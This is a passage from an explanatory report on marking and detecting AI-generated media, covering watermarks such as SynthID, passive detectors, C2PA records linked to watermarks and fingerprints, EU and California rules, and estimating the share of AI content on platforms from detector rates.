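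loss(*D*(τ(*E*(*x*))), marked) + loss(*D*(τ(*x*)), unmarked),

subject to *d*(*x*, *E*(*x*)) ≤ ε, where *d* measures how different two images look to a person and ε is the largest difference allowed.

The first term penalises the networks when the decoder misses a watermark after the change, and the second penalises them when the decoder reports one that isn't there. A watermark that disappears under compression raises the loss, so training favours patterns that survive it. The condition keeps the watermark invisible. A larger ε would permit a sturdier watermark, but people might notice it. A longer hidden message also makes the problem harder.

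No formula fully measures what people notice, so Gowal and colleagues relied on human judges. Team members saw the original and marked images side by side in random order and tried to identify the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of guessing. Outside judges saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. Pictures with large areas of flat colour, like many logos, are hard to mark invisibly, and Google deliberately leaves some unmarked.

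SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any generator, present or future. Google can also improve the decoder, as long as new versions still recognise watermarks already in circulation. SynthID detects a watermark separately from reading the identifier hidden in it, so the decoder can report a watermark even when the identifier is too damaged to recover.

The 99.98% detection rate given earlier was for ordinary changes. Rijo also reports results for the harshest settings in the same tests, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID's partner version detected 99.72% of the marked images, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. When the researchers combined several changes at full strength, SynthID detected 98.06% and the next best method detected 55.96%. Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own product, but the gap is large enough that a modest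 bias in the choice of changes wouldn't alter the ranking.

SynthID uses related methods for audio and video. It marks audio in the waveform and video frame by frame, with a separate watermark for the soundtrack. So Google's checker can find a watermark in ten seconds of a clip's audio and none in its frames, which is useful when someone has put a synthetic voice over real footage.

### Passive detection and why it gets harder

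Passive detectors work without a mark from the maker. In text, they look for patterns of phrasing. Anthropic mentions AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". It says detectors such as Pangram work from tells like these, whereas a watermark check needs the key. In images, passive detectors look for irregularities in texture, noise or lighting that a camera wouldn't produce.

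Passive detection covers content that nobody watermarked. But even when a detector is right, it usually doesn't identify which system made the content, and Gowal and colleagues regard that as the central question of provenance.

A passive detector's error rates are also harder to establish. The z-score gives a false positive rate by calculation, but a passive detector's rate has to be measured on human work. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.00003, about the level that z = 4 provides, a tester would need to run the detector on 100,000 human texts without a single false positive. The result would apply only to similar texts, so a rate measured on newspaper articles might not hold for essays by people writing in their second language. Image detectors have the same problem. The SAFE detector's accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 58.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would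 score on an even mix of real and synthetic images.

A more serious problem is that each improvement in generators removes some of the evidence available to passive detectors. Susser and colleagues point out that developers train AI systems to produce content statistically indistinguishable from human work, while these detectors depend on the imperfections that remain.

There is a mathematical limit behind this. Let *P* be the distribution of human-made items and *Q* the distribution of AI-made ones. For any passive detector,

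true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of items. If the distance is 0.05, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can find at most 6% of the AI-made items, however clever its design. The distance is generally larger for a whole essay than for a sentence, so passive detection should remain useful on long texts for longer. As *Q* approaches *P*, it fails even there.

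The limit doesn't apply to a watermark because the key creates a difference unrelated to quality. A model could imitate human prose perfectly and still pick green tokens 64% of the time, while people who don't know the key would stay near 50%. A better generator could still weaken a text watermark indirectly if its next-word predictions are more certain, because the watermark then has fewer choices to influence. Images don't have this problem when the encoder adds the watermark after the image is generated.

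### Who was marking content by December 2026

Google has the largest deployment. Rijo reports that by May 2026 it had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, up from the 10 billion items that Google's *SynthID Detector* reported a year earlier. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026), Kohli announced that Google was launching a standalone checking site. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site opened to everyone on 7 October, after more than a year of being limited to selected testers.

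According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the public can check images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Text isn't listed, although the site's original test version accepted it. Rijo adds that Google bars bulk queries. This limits how much an attacker can learn by submitting thousands of variants, but it also prevents newsrooms and researchers from using the site to check large archives.

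Apple introduced its watermarks in iOS 27.2 and the matching releases for its tablets, computers and headsets. Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026) lists the tools that add SynthID: Image Playground and Image Wand, which create pictures, and Clean Up, Expand and Spatial Framing, which alter photographs. A holiday photograph with a litter bin erased therefore carries the same kind of watermark as a wholly invented scene, so a checker who reads the watermark as "fake" will be wrong about many real photographs. A checker who takes a missing watermark to mean that no AI was used can also be wrong. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some AI edits are too small for SynthID to mark, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background.

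Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 and has since released it. The company now lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including some released before the EU's rules took effect. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text and contains nothing that identifies the user. On six older models, it may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks tokens. The signal is hidden in the model's random choices between tokens, and a model that always picks the most likely token makes no random choices.

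Images and other files from Claude get a signed C2PA record but no watermark, so a screenshot of one carries no evidence of its origin. OpenAI does put a watermark, SynthID, in its images. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported only that OpenAI might also watermark text, since it had signed the same EU code of practice as Anthropic.

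Few people can check whether Claude wrote a text. The watermark detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and for some business customers. A teacher or an ordinary reader who suspects that Claude wrote something has no official way to test it.

Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 is watermarked, and Desyatirikov tried to detect the watermark without the key. A published test detected nothing in ten attempts. Desyatirikov then designed another test, in which the model wrote out a 40-digit number that varied only in its last digit and chose one of four fruits. A watermark like SynthID-Text would make the choice depend on the preceding tokens, including that digit. On Fable, the share of answers naming the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points across digits. On two models without a watermark, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet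 5, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

By November Anthropic listed both of those models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov repeated the test. The variation on Sonnet 5 rose to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's. This is good evidence that something in the model's word choice changed when Anthropic said it did. It isn't proof, because Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect and a small open model without a watermark varied by 59 points in the same test. The planned test on Fable was also formally inconclusive, because the model refused many requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others. Desyatirikov has asked Anthropic for access to the detector, which could settle whether Fable's answers carry the watermark.

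## The case for linking records to watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark has room for a serial number but not an edit history, so some engineers want it to carry the number of a signed record and to keep a copy of that record online. If a platform strips the record from a picture, anyone who can read the watermark can use the number to find the copy. Collomosse and Parsons (2024) describe such a system, which they developed at Adobe, in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* Young and colleagues at Microsoft also favour linking the methods, but they would trust the recovered record in far fewer cases.

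C2PA calls such a link a soft binding. A soft binding should keep working after ordinary changes like compression, whereas a hard binding fails when a single byte of the file changes. A soft binding can be a watermark or a content fingerprint, but the standard forbids using it in place of a hard binding. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counted 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints on C2PA's list of approved methods in September 2026.

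Recovering the whole record is useful because readers often need information other than whether AI made the content. Collomosse and Parsons cite human rights organisations that found that most visual misinformation consists of unaltered images presented in a false context. For example, a record can show that a flood photograph captioned as today's news is ten years old, which a watermark that only marks AI content can't do.

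### Recovering a stripped record

Suppose the picture of the flooded railway station came from a service that links its watermarks to its records. In Collomosse and Parsons' design, recovery works as follows:

1. The service hides an identifier in the pixels, computes a fingerprint of the marked picture, puts the fingerprint in the manifest and signs it. It stores a copy of the manifest in an online registry.
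2. Someone posts the picture on a platform that strips the attached manifest.
3. A reader's browser finds no manifest, looks for a watermark and reads the identifier.
4. The browser sends the identifier to a directory, which returns the address of the right registry, and fetches the manifest from there.
5. The browser computes the fingerprint of the picture on the screen and compares it with the one in the manifest.
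6. If they match, the browser displays the record next to the picture.

The fifth step guards against someone copying a watermark from one picture into another. A signed fingerprint is too large to fit in the watermark itself. Adobe's open-source watermark, TrustMark, carries 100 bits. In the setting Collomosse and Parsons describe, the decoder uses 28 of them to correct up to four wrong bits. The remaining 72 still allow 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, different identifiers.

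If the watermark is unreadable, the checker can search the registry for a matching fingerprint. Collomosse and Parsons wouldn't rely on fingerprints alone. A browser would have to send a query for every picture without a manifest, which would be slow and could reveal what the user was looking at. A watermark also shows that there is a record to look for, while a failed fingerprint search wouldn't show whether the picture had lost its record or never had one.

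Linking makes the evidence dependent on the registry. If the registry is offline, or the company that ran it has closed, the identifier can't be used to find the record. Collomosse and Parsons think a single registry for all the world's images is impractical. They propose many independent registries with a shared directory on a distributed ledger, a database maintained jointly by parties who don't trust one another. Young and colleagues consider the choice between central and decentralised storage an open research question.

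### When a recovered record counts as proof

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude about a picture if an AI company used a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed the company generated and signed the picture on its own secure servers, and that its databases linked each watermark and fingerprint to a stored manifest.

The attached manifest can match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. A watermark check has five possible results: the watermark is undetectable, the checker can't reach the detector, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file, doesn't match it, or is missing from the database. A fingerprint check has the same five. That gives 75 combinations (3 × 5 × 5), and Young and colleagues list 60 as possible results of attacks and errors.

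Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed and that its record is unchanged. In 16 of these, the file still has a valid manifest with a matching hash, so the checker doesn't need the other two methods. In the remaining four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. These counts don't show how often each case occurs, and Young and colleagues expect checkers to find no provenance for most files until C2PA is more common.

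The four watermark cases apply less often than one might hope, because the stored hash matches only if whoever removed the manifest left the rest of the file unchanged. The watermark in a screenshot or a recompressed upload may lead to the correct manifest, but the hash won't match, and Young and colleagues would rate the result as low confidence because someone may have edited the picture. They suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results or clearly separate weaker ones, and that forensic investigators have access to the lower-confidence results.

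Collomosse and Parsons would show readers the recovered record whenever the fingerprints matched, while under Microsoft's stricter rule a reader with a screenshot would usually see no record. But a fingerprint that tolerates compression may also tolerate a small edit that changes the meaning, such as a different number on a street sign. When Kazempourradi and colleagues altered 1% of a picture's area, a copy-detection fingerprint called SSCD still matched the original 99% of the time. After edits to a quarter of the picture, it matched 33% of the time. The benchmark didn't include Adobe's fingerprint, which is trained to react to edits, because its code isn't public.

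Showing readers what has changed could reduce the risk. If the registry stores the original picture as well as the manifest, software can align the original with the edited version and highlight the differences. Kazempourradi and colleagues' software aligned 95.6% of edited pictures with their originals, and it located replaced text and recoloured areas well. It worked less well on AI tools that fill in a plain background, because they change few pixels.

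Young and colleagues reject fingerprints as a basis for public verdicts. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, an attacker can construct such a pair, and minor edits may leave the fingerprint unchanged. They want a person to review each possible match, which requires storing more than the fingerprint and raises the cost. They still consider fingerprints useful for manual investigations.

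Their table applies this rule even where it seems unnecessary. In eight of the 60 combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, yet they rate the result as only a possible match. A matching cryptographic hash shows that the file is identical to the signed one, however the checker found the manifest. Rating these cases as high-confidence would raise that total from 20 to 28, but it would affect few files in circulation, since most have been resized or recompressed.

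High confidence also depends on where the manifest was signed. In a data centre, the AI company controls the software that writes the manifest and the key that signs it. On a personal computer, the owner usually has administrator rights and can alter the signing software or use its key from another program. Security hardware can stop the owner from copying the key but does little to prevent this misuse. The owner could therefore produce a manifest that passes every check and describes an AI image as a photograph.

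Phones are safer, because iOS and Android can detect when an owner has bypassed the system's restrictions, and they support attestations like the Pixel 10's. Young and colleagues worry that unreliable records from less secure devices could damage trust in records signed on secure servers. They still want secure offline signing to be widely available, because people recording events in high-risk places may have no safe connection to an online service.

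### Fingerprints and the size of the registry

A simple image fingerprint describes the broad pattern of light and dark. The software shrinks the picture to a small greyscale square, measures how strongly each of 64 wave patterns is present, and writes a 1 for each that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the others. Two pictures match if their 64-bit codes differ in only a few bits. Compression barely affects the broad pattern, but cropping shifts all of it. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested PDQ, a 256-bit fingerprint from Meta, and could never find the original of an image cropped to the central 70% of each side.

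Neural networks can produce sturdier fingerprints. DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image model, ranked the original first for 91% of the same crops. Adobe's fingerprint also comes from a neural network, trained to give similar codes to resized or compressed versions of a picture and different codes to edited versions. Adobe uses it on many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator.

Every fingerprint search compares the query with the whole registry, so the risk of a false match grows with the registry's size. If the registry has *N* items and each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match, then

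expected false matches per search = *Np*.

| Items in the registry | *p* = 1 in 10 million | *p* = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 |

In a registry of 10 million pictures with a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, a search for an unregistered picture returns one false match on average. If the comparisons were independent, about 63% of such searches would return at least one. A generator that registered 10 million pictures a day would reach a billion in 100 days, and a search would then return 100 false matches on average.

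Tightening the threshold lowers *p* but makes the fingerprint miss more true copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered *p* from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million, the share of altered copies that DINOv2-S found fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. Limiting false matches to one search in a hundred in a registry of 10 million would require a *p* of 1 in a billion, which their test was too small to measure.

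Most of the false matches in their test came from near-copies, such as the same artwork on phone cases for different models. They removed as many near-copies as they could before the main test. With the near-copies left in and each threshold set to allow false matches in 1% of searches, no method found more than 24% of altered copies. The registry's operator must therefore decide whether two versions of a design count as one item or two, and the benchmark suggests that this decision matters more than the choice of fingerprint.

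A second check on each candidate match may not solve the problem. Collomosse and Parsons found such a check essential, and they use a second neural network to compare the query with each candidate and reject the wrong ones. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried a more traditional check, which looks for matching details in the same arrangement, but it didn't improve detection at the same false-match rate. Near-copies share their details as well as their overall appearance. Adobe's network may do better, but there is no public test of it at this scale.

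### Testing watermarks and fingerprints together

Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, is especially useful because it tests watermarks and fingerprints on the same files. It covers 39 watermark configurations and 35 fingerprints for images, audio and video, all using openly available methods. The three researchers work for a company that makes provenance software, but the company developed none of the methods tested.

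The image registry contained 98,985 product photographs. The researchers put watermarked copies of registered pictures through 35 changes, including compression, cropping, rotation and added text. They set the fingerprint threshold at a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, or about one false match per hundred searches in a registry of this size. They used other collections, other changes and looser thresholds for audio and video.

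| Medium | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2-S) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, vPDQ) | 92% | 58% | 92% |

For images, at least one of the two methods succeeded for 69% of copies. That figure would have been about 85% if the methods had failed independently, but both tended to fail on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, and pictures placed inside a screenshot of an app or on top of another photograph. The watermark did better with noise and added text, and the fingerprint did better with added borders and slight rotation.

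The 69% is an average over changes the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict how many pictures on the web a checker could trace. It also counts a success if either method works, and doesn't measure how often a working system would choose the wrong record when the two disagreed.

AudioSeal's message has only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 identifiers, and two of the 200 marked recordings received the same identifier by chance. For video, the researchers checked whether the watermark matched an identifier they already knew. Someone who found a video stripped of its record wouldn't know the identifier, so the 92% result doesn't show that the watermark could identify one video in a large registry.

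The benchmark also shows why a checker should look up an identifier before drawing conclusions from it. The four versions of TrustMark reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of 85 unmarked images, counting an image if the detector found a watermark in the original or in any of three mildly altered copies. The rate for a single reading was 2.1% to 4.4%. These false alarms occur because the error-correcting decoder accepts any string of bits close enough to a valid code, and the random-looking bits from an unmarked image are sometimes close enough.

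A tool that displayed "watermark found" after each of these readings would mislabel many pictures, but one that looked up the identifier would almost never attach the wrong record. In the setting the benchmark used, TrustMark's identifier has 61 bits, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible values. If false readings are spread evenly over those values, each has about a 4 in a trillion chance of matching an entry in a registry of 10 million. A fingerprint search of the same registry, at a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, would return one wrong record on average, so there is a strong argument for trying the watermark first.

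The two methods can also interfere with each other. Of the fingerprints on C2PA's list, only the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) is an open standard that covers several media. Adding a TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC fingerprints of 62% of images enough that they no longer matched their unmarked originals. The figure was 0.3% for PDQ and 5.7% for DINOv2-S. ISCC trims plain borders before computing its code, and Kazempourradi and colleagues think the faint watermark changed how much of the white background it trimmed. The solution is to add the watermark first and then fingerprint the version that will be published. When the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals instead, ISCC's detection of altered copies fell from 47% to 19%.

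### What the law asks of AI providers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe a method or a minimum detection rate. Young and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

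The duty applied immediately to systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, gave them the extra four months. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply. Independent experts wrote it, as Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Following the code is voluntary, but the duty is binding.

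The Act's four requirements are easier to meet with linked methods than with one method alone. A C2PA record is interoperable but does not survive a screenshot, while a proprietary watermark usually survives one but is not interoperable. It is less clear whether a single method, like the signed record on Claude's images, would be enough.

California's AI Transparency Act is more specific, requiring AI providers to include a hidden disclosure in their content, with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the date of creation. They must also give users the option of a visible disclosure and offer the public a detection tool. Both disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. When Young and colleagues described the Act in January 2026, legislators were still amending it, and the providers' duties were due to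 begin in August.

Young and colleagues object that no current method can deliver this, because skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible marks. The words "technically feasible" weaken the demand, and may require only the best available method. Linking could reasonably be that method, because the stored record can hold the required details and a surviving watermark can be used to find it.

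The version of the Act that Young and colleagues describe also requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show it to users and, where feasible, keep it with the content. If platforms comply, fewer records will need to be recovered. But the wording could cover the unsigned metadata that cameras have written for decades. Young and colleagues warn that platforms might then show users a date or source that anyone could have edited.

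## The case for measuring AI content in bulk instead of judging single items

Engineers link records to watermarks so that a checker can trace a particular file. Susser and colleagues think watermarks are poor evidence about single items, especially texts, but much better for measuring how much AI content a platform or field contains. They compare this to wastewater testing, which lets epidemiologists see how far a disease has spread through a town without testing individual residents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists tracking the spread and effects of AI content as a use of watermarks, metadata and detectors.

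A university could run a detector on one essay and charge the student with cheating, or run the same detector on a whole year's essays and, if the total AI content is high, change how it assesses students.

### Objections to judging single items

Susser and colleagues point out that most people reason badly about probabilities. They give the example of a professor who hears that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing synthetic text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. A watermark detector reports a p-value, which is not such a likelihood because it doesn't account for how common watermarked essays are.

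In their view, courts are an exception because lawyers have to explain the evidence, opposing experts can contest it, and a judge oversees the process. Plagiarism cases have fewer of these safeguards, although enthusiasm for detectors is greatest there.

Watermark removal also matters less when AI content is measured in bulk. A determined person can remove the watermark from one item, but disabling watermarks across a platform would be complicated even for a skilled attacker. Susser and colleagues add that creators who face no penalty have little reason to try.

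Bulk measurement also avoids the risk of attackers querying a public detector, because only the platform or a few researchers need access. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes a phased plan for its text watermark that gives researchers access first, which suits bulk measurement. But researchers also need a representative sample of the platform's content, and usually only the platform can provide one.

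A signal too weak to identify one item can still be strong in a large sample. Suppose 63,000 of a million posts carry a watermark, and a detector finds only 10% of them, with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 6,300 marked posts and 9,370 unmarked ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Yet if no posts were marked, it would flag about 10,000, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 200. The total of 15,670 flags is far more than chance would produce, so many posts must be marked, and the estimated share is 6.3%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about mixed documents in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, where a checker can sometimes detect that watermarked passages are present even when locating them is mathematically impossible.

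### Music streaming and preprints

Susser and colleagues describe two uses for bulk measurement. In one, a music streaming service could measure the share of synthetic music in each genre, or in the plays that earn royalties, to set its recommendation and payment policies. A watermark may identify a fully synthetic song, but it will be weaker in a recording that someone only edited with AI. Susser and colleagues consider a weak watermark poor grounds for removing a song or stopping its royalties, but it would still contribute to the total. Publishing the totals might also influence listeners and advertisers without any action against individual songs.

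The streaming service Deezer already publishes bulk figures on AI music, using a passive detector instead of watermarks. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. AI music's share is therefore very large when measured by uploads, which matter for planning the service's storage, but very small when measured by streams, which matter to musicians worried about income.

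Deezer's figures can also correct listeners' impressions. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of people who stream music thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people had some. But 72% also wanted to know when their platform recommends such a track, which requires identifying individual tracks.

Deezer also acts on individual tracks, and had excluded more than 42 million from its recommendations by August 2026. This weakens the argument that creators won't bother to evade measurement. A detector that can measure AI content across a platform can usually flag single items too, so the argument holds only if creators trust the platform never to use it that way.

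The other scenario is scientific writing. The preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not been peer-reviewed, because AI-written submissions were overwhelming its moderators. Susser and colleagues regard this as a decision about the whole system, based on a rough impression when watermarks could have provided numbers. They contrast it with arXiv's controversial bans on authors whose papers cite non-existent works.

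Researchers can estimate totals for scientific writing without watermarks. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) studied peer reviews at AI conferences and avoided classifying individual reviews because detectors were unreliable. The researchers gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers had received and collected the reviews it wrote. This gave them typical word frequencies for human text, *P*, and for AI text, *Q*. They then looked for the share α that made the mixture

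(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

fit the real reviews best, after testing the method on mixtures whose α they knew. The result, as *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports it, was that AI had probably written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text soon after ChatGPT's release. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) applies the same approach to research papers and cites earlier tests in which its error was below 3.5%.

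### Working out the estimate

Suppose a platform runs a watermark detector on a random sample of posts and flags 6% of them. The detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 80%. If *f* is the flagged share, *m* the share that really carry the watermark, *t* the true positive rate and *u* the false positive rate, then

*f* = *tm* + *u*(1 − *m*), so *m* = (*f* − *u*) / (*t* − *u*).

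Here *m* = (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 6.3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the derivation. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the test provides no information.

The 6.3% covers only posts with a watermark. To estimate all AI content, the platform has to divide by the coverage, the share that makers mark. If marked systems make half of the AI content on the platform, the total is 6.3% / 0.5, or about 12.7%. The answer depends heavily on that assumption:

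| Assumed coverage | Estimated share of AI content |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0% |
| 70% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 12.7% |
| 30% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 63.3% |

With 10,000 posts, chance alone gives the 12.7% estimate a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way. If coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the estimate could be anywhere from 9% to 21%, and checking more posts wouldn't narrow that range.

### Why unmarked content causes the largest error

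AI content from makers who don't mark their output is usually the largest source of error because the detector provides no information about it. A platform can measure the detector's false positive rate by running it on human work and its true positive rate by running it on marked samples, but it needs another source to estimate coverage, the share of AI content that is marked.

Susser and colleagues accept that the method works only if a "critical mass" of AI content carries watermarks. They expect this to be achievable because a few companies dominate the market, and they think self-hosted models would produce only a trace amount of content by comparison. But the large companies leave gaps in their watermarking of text. Google and Anthropic mark text from Gemini and Claude. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI's watermark,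 textGrain, is optional for customers who use its models through the API. For ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI announced the watermark only for text in the EU. A forum with mostly American users could therefore have a much smaller share of its AI text watermarked than a European one.

Market share is also a poor guide to coverage on a particular platform, because people who expect the platform to act against AI content will prefer generators that leave no watermark. Coverage would then be lowest where the platform is most concerned about AI content.

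Anthropic points out that its key can't reveal whether another company's AI wrote a text, so a platform needs several detectors even for marked content. If it ran five, each with an independent false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 5% of posts even if none were marked. The platform should therefore correct each company's count for false positives before adding the counts up, and allow for posts counted twice because two companies' models worked on them.

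Changes in coverage can also look like changes in AI use. If AI content stays at 12.7% of a platform while coverage rises from 25% to 50%, the marked share doubles from 3.2% to 6.3%. Someone who tracked text watermarks through the second half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were introducing theirs, could easily mistake the rollout for a surge in AI writing.

The word-frequency method can partly check how much AI text carries a watermark, because it doesn't depend on watermarks. If the method estimated an AI share of 12% for a set of papers and watermark detection found a marked share of 6%, about half of the AI text would be watermarked. This works only while AI text differs measurably from human text and the researchers' AI samples resemble the AI text people currently use.

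### When the detector's error rates are wrong

Susser and colleagues consider watermark detection largely calibrated by construction, unlike wastewater testing. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, give strong reasons to doubt this. They tested ten watermarks, each with 1,000 random keys and an intended false positive rate of 1%. The average rate across keys was usually close to 1% or lower, but a company uses one key for everything, and some keys had much higher rates. With the green-list watermark, up to 14.7% of keys had a false positive rate above 1.5%, depending on the kind of text.

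Human texts resemble one another, so if a watermark key happens to count common word pairs as green, it raises the score of almost everything people write. These errors are all in the same direction, so a large sample doesn't average them out.

The kind of content can matter even more. Dao and colleagues calibrated one version of the SynthID text detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked passages of ordinary web text. On unwatermarked Python code, it flagged over a third on average. A code-hosting site that relied on the 1% figure would conclude that about 41% of its programs carried a watermark when none did. They suspect that Google uses this version but can't confirm it. For watermarks whose false positive rate comes from a formula, they recommend a much stricter threshold, although it would catch somewhat less watermarked text. This fix doesn't apply to this SynthID detector, because its threshold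 comes from sample texts.

A bulk survey can handle false positives more easily than an accuser can, because it needs only their average rate across the content it covers. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that correcting for detector errors requires unbiased accuracy figures for the application at hand. For a code site, that means testing the actual watermarking key on programs known to be human-made. Old programs could serve, but the results may not hold for newer ones, since Dao and colleagues found that a SynthID detector's calibration on web text worsened as the gap in years between the calibration and test texts grew.

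Precise calibration matters most for weak signals. In the example of a million posts, if the false positive rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the same 15,670 flags would imply that 0.8% of posts were marked, not 6.3%. With the stronger detector, which finds 80% of marked posts, the same mistake only moves the estimate from 6.3% to 5.7%. Weak watermarks are therefore good enough for bulk measurement only if analysts know the false positive rate very accurately.

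The true positive rate can also be far from the assumed value. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change. If all the marked posts had been edited that much, a 6% flag rate would mean that 31% of posts were marked. *Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a provider calibrates a detector on clean output and the detector then misses almost all the marked documents in circulation. Researchers can reduce this error by testing edited samples, but they have to guess how people edit.

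A researcher could estimate what share of the words came from a watermarked model instead of counting flagged posts. Li and colleagues proved that green-list counts alone can't determine that share. If 57% of tokens are green, the whole text may carry a weak watermark, or half may carry a stronger one that makes 64% of its tokens green while the unmarked half is 50% green. Some other watermarks give each token a continuous score, and the distribution of these scores can distinguish the two cases.

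### What a total can't show about a person

Accountability often means finding out who made a particular image, or which company's model produced it. An estimate that 12.7% of a platform's images are AI-made doesn't help the victim of a fake nude photograph identify the person responsible. Similarly, a university that estimates that 12.7% of its essays contain AI text can't tell from that figure which students to question.

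Susser and colleagues largely accept this limit. They offer bulk measurement as an alternative or a complement to judging single items, and they expect its results to change institutions' policies more often than to support punishments. They also argue that perfect enforcement is unattainable, so reducing the overall level of harmful synthetic content is a more realistic goal. This answer is reasonable for a flood of low-quality songs or papers, where the harm comes from the volume, but weak for fraud or sexual images, where one item can do serious damage and the victim needs to know who is responsible.

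A total across many items is enough to decide how many moderators to hire, whether to change an exam, or whether a labelling law is working. It can also help hold institutions to account. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* applies the passive detector Pangram to sets of government documents to monitor how governments use AI, without proving who wrote any one page. Because each company has its own key, watermark totals could show how much of a platform's synthetic text came from each company that marks its output. These totals would include text that a model heavily edited as well as text it wrote, since Anthropic's watermark can't distinguish the two.

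Comparisons between groups need more care. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) uses word frequencies to reach the finding in its title without accusing any one author. A similar comparison using watermarks could show a difference that doesn't exist. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of native speakers' papers and 3% of other authors' papers, and nobody had used AI, the standard correction would still give an estimate that 2.5% of the second group's papers contained marked text. Susser and colleagues call for studies of this kind of bias before anyone relies on the totals.

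The flags behind a total can also lead to false accusations if people are tempted to use them against individuals. In a sample of 10,000 posts with the original rates, the detector flags 600, of which about 506 carry the watermark and 94 do not. A flagged post therefore has an 84% chance of carrying the watermark, by the formula for a positive test in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. The 94 errors barely affect the total, because the correction subtracts them, but each could be a false accusation.

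Several flags against one person can be weaker evidence than they seem, because the detector's errors may not be independent. If an account has 100 posts and the detector flags 12, the chance of that many false positives is less than one in a billion, provided each error is independent. Dao and colleagues' findings suggest that this assumption is unsafe. Someone who repeats favourite phrases or posts mostly code could trigger the same false positive repeatedly.

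## Do records survive ordinary sharing?

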